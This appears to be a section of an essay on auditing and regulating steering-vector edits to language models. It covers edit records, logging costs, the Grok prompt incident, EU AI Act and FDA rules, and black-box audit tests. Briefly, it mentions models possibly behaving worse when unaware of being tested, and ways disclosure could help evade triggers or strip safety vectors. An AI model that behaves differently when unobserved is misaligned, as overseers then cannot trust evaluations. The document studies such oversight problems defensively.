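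Suppose an edit is meant to make answers friendlier, and a user writes, "I worked out that 15% of 80 is 15. Is that right?" The unedited model replies that the answer is 12. Anyone who knows the edit's name will predict a warmer tone, but it is harder to predict whether the edited model will still correct the user. If a participant puts the chance of a correction at 80%, they score 0.04 if the model corrects the user and 0.64 if it doesn't (lower is better). Unlike a count of correct answers, this score penalises people who are more confident than they are accurate.

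The prompts need to include some where the target behaviour changes, some where only another behaviour changes, and some where nothing noticeable changes. Without the last two kinds, a participant could do well by answering "friendlier" every time. The researchers can sort the prompts by running the edit on them beforehand. They should report a separate score for each kind, since an explanation might help people predict the intended effect but not the side effects.

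The comparison between explanations and examples matters most. If the two groups do equally well, people have learned no more from the explanation than they could have from ten pairs of answers. Examples may well be hard to improve on. In Labarta and colleagues' study, seven of the eight participants valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing.

Such a test would need many more people than most of these studies had. A standard rule says that an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' average accuracy takes about

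n = 16(σ/d)²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between people. If σ is 10 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 64 people per group. A difference of 2 points, the size of the gain in Hong and Roth's study, takes 400. The studies in which people used an editing tool themselves had between eight and 16 participants each.

A smaller version would fit into existing tools. Before each run, the tool could prompt users to write down the result they expect and how sure they are. For instance, after a participant corrected the banana, the researchers could show ten new images and ask which labels the same slider settings would change. Someone who found the correction by trial and error would probably do little better than guess, even though the correction itself worked.

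## Records, disclosure and responsibility

A company can switch on an edit before anyone can predict its effects well. If the edit later causes harm, people will want to know who added it, why, and whether it changed a particular answer. They can find out only if the company kept an edit record, which is stored information that lets someone inspect the edit and replay its action on a given answer.

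### Why an edit calls for an account

The argument that accountability requires understandable edits has three premises:

1. An edit is a deliberate act by someone we can identify.
2. That person or company should be able to say what they meant the edit to do and what it did.
3. People whom the edit affects need grounds to contest it.

Edits are clearly deliberate. Much of a model's behaviour comes out of training without anyone choosing it, but a steering vector is in the code because somebody put it there. Still, people may not know much about the edits they add. Sinii and colleagues, for example, chose the goal for their mathematics vectors, and reinforcement learning found the directions. Responsibility may also be split. One laboratory might publish a vector, a company might add it to a software library, and another company might use it in a hiring tool. We can identify who did what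 only if each of them leaves a record.

Whoever makes an edit can state its purpose before testing it, but has to measure its effect. The most direct way to measure the effect on a single decision is to run the same prompt with and without the edit. Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a model that has been edited to make it more cautious, and the model recommends refusing an applicant. If it recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs with the edit and in 20 of 100 without it, the edit very probably caused that recommendation, even if nobody knows what the edit's vector represents.

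The applicant can use this result only if they know the edit exists and can get somebody to run the comparison. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without insight into the reasons. The comparison alone doesn't give the applicant those reasons. To argue that the refusal was unfair, they would need to know what "cautious" meant in practice, such as whether the edit counts a short work history against people.

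The premises therefore justify keeping a record of every edit that affects people and, when someone contests a decision, explaining the grounds on which the edit acts. They don't show that anyone has to trace the edit through thousands of connections, although people usually draw that conclusion from them.

### Whether testing is enough

One objection is that if an edit passes tests as good as medical trials, we shouldn't ask for more. We accept medicines on the strength of trials even when nobody knows how they work. For example, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of its effect.

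I think this is right about mechanisms, up to a point. But a drug trial is informative because later patients resemble the participants and take the same drug. An engineer can change an edit's strength in seconds, or move the edit to a new model, and the earlier results may no longer apply. McKenzie and colleagues found that even an ordinary sentence in the system prompt can matter. Unlike a patient's body, users can also deliberately search for inputs on which an edit fails.

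The comparison with medicines also supports keeping records. Manufacturers number their batches and list known side effects, and doctors report new ones, so regulators can trace a problem that the trials missed. Edits are easier to investigate than medicines in one respect, because we can rerun an answer without the edit but can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug.

Good tests can justify using an edit that nobody fully understands, as long as the inputs resemble the tested ones and someone keeps checking that they do. Understanding the edit matters more when a harmful input may be too rare to appear in tests, or when the model changes too often to repeat the tests after each change.

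### What belongs in an edit record

| Item | What to store | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector or feature | The numbers themselves, or the feature's number, dictionary and new amount, plus the source prompts | Rebuild the edit and look for unintended contrasts |
| Layer and positions | The layer, the exact point within it, and the tokens edited | Apply the edit in the same place |
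| Strength | The number, its unit and any rescaling | Reproduce the edit's size and work out its upper limit |
| Triggering rule | The condition, threshold and direction of comparison, or the gate's weights | Check which inputs switch the edit on |
| Model version | A code that identifies the exact weights, and the system prompt | Tell whether old test results still apply |
| Purpose | The intended effect, written down before testing | Compare the results with a fixed aim |
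| Author | Who built, approved and changed the edit, with dates | Ask for reasons and spot unauthorised changes |
| Test results | The side-effect report, with individual outcomes and control vectors | Repeat the analysis or do a new one |
| Action on each answer | The edit's version, and each switch decision or gate value | Replay the answer with and without the edit |

*AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods of uncovering hidden behaviours in models, gives an example of part of such a record. It multiplies its "honesty" vectors by 0.75 and another kind by 1.25, then adds them at layer 40, at every token position. It also explains how it built the vectors and says it chose these strengths because they were best at drawing confessions from the models on a development set. It computes a separate vector for each model, so the record also has to include the model version.

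Leaving out a small detail can make the description of an edit ambiguous. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) say that they add their vector to a layer's attention output, but also that they add it after normalisation and before the feed-forward block. If the vector joins the attention output, it enters the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. If it joins only the normalised input to the feed-forward block, it affects other components only through that block. An auditor would need the code to tell which they did.

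Keeping individual test results lets people answer questions that nobody thought of when the tests were run. *SteerCheck* (2026) compared an edit meant to reduce sycophancy with several families of control vectors, and kept the random seed and result of every draw. These records later made it possible to check how closely the controls resembled the edit. In one family, the top 5% had a cosine of at least 0.574 with the steering vector, so they were far from unrelated to it. An average score alone wouldn't have revealed this resemblance, which changed how to interpret one of the study's preregistered results.

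An auditor also has to judge whether the tests were any good, and the field has no agreed standards for this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made them impossible to compare directly. The paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. The lessons would then be turned into guidelines, modeled partly on MIAME, a list of the minimum that biologists should report about experiments measuring the activity of many genes at once.

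Lan and colleagues also want reviewers to track which results a claim depends on. If a developer calls an edit safe partly because a probe identified its vector as "honesty", anyone who later disproves the probe's result could find the safety claim that relied on it. But their current guideline for steering is to evaluate it on diverse benchmarks, which is too general to settle a dispute. They acknowledge that such guidelines are high-level and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct.

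### What the record costs

The last item in the table is the only one that grows with every answer. Its size depends on whether the company saves the model's activations or only what the edit did. Both are harder to save for large models, because engineers split each layer across several GPUs and normally discard activations as the model generates text.

Desai and colleagues built a system that records activations and applies steering vectors during ordinary generation on four GPUs. They tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. Earlier tools often ran the model again to inspect each layer, whereas theirs saves the vectors for each new token as the model computes them and translates them with the logit lens afterwards. The storage is easy to calculate:

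number of values = tokens × numbers per vector × layers × kinds of activation

Saving one kind of activation for a 1,500-token answer from the largest model means storing 1,500 × 8,192 × 80 values, or about 983 million. At two bytes each, they take up 1.97 GB. Saving the attention, feed-forward and whole-layer outputs takes about 5.9 GB.

A record of what the edit did is much smaller. The table assumes one gate value per token and layer for an adaptive edit, and a 32-byte code that identifies the version for a constant edit.

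| What the company saves | One 1,500-token answer | A million such answers |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of activation | 1.97 GB | About 2 million GB |
| Gate values | 240 kB | 240 GB |
| Version of a constant edit | 32 bytes | 32 MB |

Saving every activation of a busy service is impractical, but logging what an edit did takes little storage. The edit's vector takes up only about 16 kB, and the company has to store it just once. It will usually be enough to log the text and what the edit did, and to capture full activations for a small sample or when somebody disputes an answer.

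Desai and colleagues' speed measurements are weaker evidence than the storage arithmetic. They report about 20 tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter model, but the caption of one speed table still contains an instruction to replace dummy values, and the steering results list layers 35 and 62 for a model with only 32 layers. They also compare their system with a slower logging tool, not with the same model running without logging, so we can't tell how much logging would slow a service. The system saves vectors only for newly generated tokens, so its log would miss an edit that acts on the prompt, as Turner and colleagues' does.

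Full disclosure also has risks. A published triggering rule can help someone word a harmful request so that it falls just below the threshold. If the model's weights are public, anyone can also subtract a published safety vector. The logs contain users' conversations, and deleting the text but keeping the activations wouldn't fully protect users' privacy, because activation oracles can sometimes reconstruct words near the point where an activation was recorded.

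As a compromise, a company can disclose the edit's existence, purpose, dates and main test results, and give the full record to an auditor under confidentiality. When the edit goes live, the company can also publish a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If anyone later changes even one number in the record, its hash will no longer match the published one. The hash doesn't prove that the company was running that edit, so the auditor still has to replay some logged answers.

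### A changed instruction and a changed vector

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

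According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever changed Grok's prompt had got around xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. The company promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could read and comment on each change.

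Publishing the prompt works well for this kind of change because any reader can see that an instruction about South Africa doesn't belong in a general chatbot's prompt. But it doesn't settle every question. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same change was behind Grok's comments questioning the Holocaust death toll. Readers also have to trust that the prompt on GitHub is the one in use.

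Suppose somebody had added a steering vector with the same effect. The published prompt would have stayed the same, and publishing the vector too wouldn't have helped most readers, because only someone with the model's weights could test it. Anyone who publishes a vector also has to publish its purpose, examples of its effects and independent test results, and readers have to trust whoever produced them.

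A log of who changed what, and a rule that a second person must approve each change, would work equally well for prompts and vectors. Neither control requires anyone to understand the numbers in a vector, and both address the fault that xAI admitted to.

### Where developers use edits

Laboratories report using edits to test models before release. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published alongside the model, Anthropic describes suppressing internal representations related to being tested, to see whether the model behaved worse when it was less aware of the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' vectors for being tested belong to the same line of work. Laboratories use these edits for measurement and don't include them in the model customers receive.

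Anthropic also ran the best-known public demonstration of such an edit. For a day in May 2024, people could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value. The model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Users knew about the edit because it was the point of the demonstration.

Goodfire's tool for editing features of Llama 3 let outside users make edits, which is closer to a product. No one has confirmed whether any of the large commercial chatbots ran a steering vector in 2026. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none did, since developers have no general duty to disclose an edit.

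### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, and Annex I covers AI in products that have separate safety laws, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

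None of the articles below mentions activations or steering vectors, so their effect on edits depends on how regulators interpret more general words.

| Article | Main requirement | Does it reach an edit? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications | Only if the edit counts as a relevant event |
| 13, transparency | The provider gives deployers instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limitations and planned changes | It reaches the edit's effect on performance, but probably not the vector |
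| 14, human oversight | People can monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Indirectly, because they can reject an answer without knowing about the edit |
| 43, assessment | The provider reassesses the system after a substantial modification | Yes, if the edit is a substantial modification |
| 86, explanation | An affected person can ask about the system's role and the main elements of a decision | Perhaps, if the edit influenced the decision |

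The logging duty described on the European Commission's *Article 12* page is broad, but it leaves most of what the logs contain to the provider. It lists specific minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* finds that current logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log would not show an edit unless the provider gave the model a new version number whenever it changed the edit.

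The European Commission's *Article 13* covers information for deployers, the organisations that use a system, not for the public. This includes information that helps deployers interpret the output, and a company could reasonably describe an edit there. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and notice unexpected performance. An undisclosed edit could make this harder, because they would be comparing the system with an outdated idea of how it behaves.

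The rule on modifications is the most likely to apply to an edit that a company adds later. Under the Act's definition, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a modification is substantial if it happens after the system goes on the market, the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's assessed purpose. The definition doesn't require a change to the weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

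Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses a case that closely resembles an edit. A company's personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change how a recruitment system weighs applicants and to lower the shortlist cut-off. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr treats the case as a grey area, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. He also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that plans for "adjustments to tone and caution" from the start could perhaps make many edits without a new assessment.

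The Act's explanation right comes closest to giving people grounds to contest an edit. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation when a high-risk system's output contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from the later dates, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then. In the loan example, a bank could also cite the applicant's income and debts, without mentioning the edit, and claim to have explained the main elements of the decision.

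An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so an edit like the imagined Grok vector could fall outside all these duties. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model can become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing whether its supplier edits the model. Older systems may not be covered either, because the high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only after their design changes significantly.

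Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and keep relevant data. It could use these powers to ask for an edit record. But if the company never logged which edit was running, an order to keep data can't recover that information.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new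 application.

A similar plan for an edit might allow the company to apply one vector, at strengths from 0 to 2, to one version of a model. It would list the tests to repeat after each adjustment, the scores that the edited model must reach, and the conditions for switching the edit off. A new vector, a different trigger or an updated model would need fresh approval. The reviewer would know how far the company could change the edit without having to understand how the vector works.

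The EU rules have a similar exception for planned changes, but often with less outside review. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, as it stood before the 2026 amendments, providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, without an independent body. So a company could write a permissive plan for its edits and then approve the plan itself, which the FDA's procedure doesn't allow.

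Even a carefully reviewed plan can miss effects on other systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes the score to two others, which help set the dose of anaesthetic and watch for complications. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what a given score means, so the other two may work less well even though nobody has changed them. An edit to the first model could have the same effect, so the companies responsible for the other systems need to know about it.

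### What outsiders can detect

People who can only send prompts and read answers can test whether a service behaves like the model it claims to offer. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For example, an auditor could generate 99 answers to a prompt with that copy, add the service's answer, and rank all 100 by some score. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to take any rank. Over many prompts, too many answers near one end suggest a different model. The test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest company could otherwise recognise the auditor and serve the real model.

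An honest company may also use different settings from the auditor's, such as a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by calculating how likely each answer is under the claimed model and looking for individual answers that stay unusual at every temperature. One audit uses 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU.

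*API-TAIL* tests for substituted models, and how well it detects steering is unknown. A strong constant edit would probably make many answers unusual enough to notice. An edit that acts on few requests is much harder to catch. If it affects one request in 1,000, there is about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that a random sample of 200 requests will include no affected ones. An auditor who suspects that a particular subject triggers the edit can do much better by writing prompts about that subject.

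Both tests also need a copy of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots. Outsiders can instead save answers to a fixed set of prompts, repeat the prompts later, and compare the answers using the method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025). The method samples many answers before and after a change, measures how similar they are in meaning, and tests whether the difference is larger than random variation would produce. This can reveal an edit made between the two samples, but not one that was there from the start.

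A positive result shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new system prompt, further training or a steering vector. No test of the answers can distinguish a constant edit from an equivalent change to the weights.

Outside tests are more informative if the company has disclosed its edit to an auditor who has a copy of the model. The auditor can apply the edit to the copy and test whether the copy's answers match those of the public service. If they don't, either the record is incomplete or the company is running something else.
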